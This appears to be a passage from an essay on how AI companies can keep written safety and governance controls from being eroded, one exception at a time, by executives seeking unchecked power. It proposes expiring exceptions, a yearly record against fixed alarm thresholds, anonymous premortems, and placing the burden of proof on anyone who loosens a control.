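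An outsider who enforces a company's written limits must stay independent of the company. Hassabis has said that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. After the sale, he worked for Google, which had made him that promise. A regulator can also become too friendly with a company to refuse its requests. And a company can reinterpret a rule without formally changing it, for example by deciding that a new use of a model is "research" and needs no review.

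A rule that is hard to loosen can also preserve a mistake. If a safety test turns out to predict nothing, staff may spend months running it while they wait for permission to stop. The company could remain free to tighten rules on its own, and the outsider could have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to examine the evidence for loosening one. If the outsider did not answer in time, the old rule would stay in force. This would slightly delay the correction of bad rules, but it would require the company to show its evidence before loosening any rule.

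### Exceptions that expire

In an emergency, a company may not be able to wait 30 days, but it can suspend a rule at once and set a date on which the rule returns unless someone renews the exception. That way, a temporary measure does not outlast its reason just because nobody ended it. The people who run the access system can enforce the date by setting permissions to expire automatically. If the permissions that Kastner's fictional chief executive collected had expired after a week, he would have had to keep asking for them.

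Renewal can become routine, as it did when Mulloy waived the launch constraint on the shuttle for six flights in a row. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. Expiry works better when the person who benefits from an exception cannot renew it alone. The US government used a section of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013, so legislators knew about it when the section came up for renewal in 2015. The section lapsed when the Senate failed to agree on an extension, and Congress restored it a day later in a form that ended the bulk collection.

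A company's form for renewing an exception could show when the exception began and how many times the company has renewed it. After the second renewal, the company could treat the exception as a permanent change that needs outside consent.

### A one-page record of a year

Even if every exception has a good reason, somebody needs to add them up. For example, a company could keep a page listing five controls and whether each is in force at the end of each quarter.

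| Is the control in force? | January 1 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests finish before staff use a new model | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Two people approve each grant of access to the training system | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| All research staff can read safety test results | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The company logs executives' use of its models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
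| The board's safety committee meets staff without managers present | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Controls changed this quarter | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Controls different from January 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Staff also get a notice each quarter. The first says early use of a new model helps engineers find faults. The second cites a leak and a shortage of approvers during an office move. The third mentions legal advice in the executives' logs. The fourth says committee members are short of time, so it seems to be about scheduling. Someone who reads only the notices learns of one or two changes at a time and sees that at least three of the five controls stayed the same that quarter.

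Someone who reads the record in December sees that none of the original controls remains. One person can now give an executive access to the training system, and nobody logs what the executive does with the company's models. Most researchers cannot see the test results, and worried employees can no longer tell the board in a private meeting.

The record does not show whether the changes were justified, and an honest company will also change some controls. Suppose each control at such a company has a 10% chance each quarter of changing for a good reason, independently of the others, and does not change back. The table shows how often that company would reach different alarm thresholds within a year.

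| Alarm line: controls different from January 1 | When the example reaches it | Chance that the honest company reaches it within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Q2 | 56% |
| 3 | Q2 | 23% |
| 4 | Q3 | 5% |
| 5 | Q4 | 0.5% |

An alarm triggered by two changes would be false in more than half of all years, and colleagues would soon ignore it. An alarm triggered by five would almost never be false, but by then every control would be gone. The company can use both a low and a high threshold if it matches the response to the strength of the evidence. Two changes might require the chief executive to explain them to the board in writing, while four might suspend further changes until an outsider has examined them all. Employees can use the same thresholds for their personal limits.

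Whoever keeps the record should not report to the executives whose powers it covers. The board's secretary could keep it and send copies to all staff and to an embedded evaluator. The keeper should check practice as well as policy, for instance by reviewing the last twenty grants of access.

A leader could still make the record useless by choosing controls that will never change, or by starting a new page each January that treats the current arrangements as the baseline. The original column therefore has to stay on every later page. Anthropic's roadmap preserves its original goals in a similar way, but a list of goals does not show who has gained control over the company's models. Yes-or-no entries can also hide a gradual weakening of controls, like the lake records in Liu and colleagues' study.

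### Premortems and the burden of proof

To choose which controls to record, a company has to guess how things might go wrong. In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007, a team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed, and each member writes down why. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI companies hold one before deploying a model, because working out the chain of decisions that could lead to disaster forces people to state what risks they are accepting.

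To identify ways a power grab could happen, a board could ask people from several teams to imagine that, two years from now, a chief executive has escaped every check, and to explain how it happened. Reading the answers together could reveal a combination of changes that no one person would have thought of. The board or an outsider should collect the answers anonymously, since few people would answer candidly if the chief executive were collecting them. The question should be about the position rather than the person who now holds it, so that nobody has to accuse a colleague.

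There is little evidence that premortems work. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989) found that people gave longer explanations for an event when they were told to treat it as certain, but longer explanations are not necessarily more accurate. A premortem also goes out of date as the company changes.

Barkett and colleagues would combine premortems with a rule about the burden of proof. A company that releases a model in stages often moves to the next stage unless someone shows that the last one failed, which is the same reversal of the burden of proof that Lund noticed too late at Thiokol. They want companies to require positive evidence of safety before each advance, and to separate the people who can stop a release from those who can approve it. They would treat earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof". They also want companies to record safety objections,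 answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to launch.

The same rule can protect the five controls. An executive who wants to stop logging a model's use would have to show that another arrangement would catch misuse as well as the logs do. A year without known misuse would not be enough, because the logs may have deterred it. The company should decide beforehand what evidence would suffice, or that standard will drift too.

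A leader could also use the rule to block the return of a control that has been removed. Restoring it is itself a change, so the leader could demand proof that the company needs it. The rule should therefore treat the arrangements of January 1 as the default, so that anyone who wants to keep the logs switched off has to make the case again each time the exception expires.
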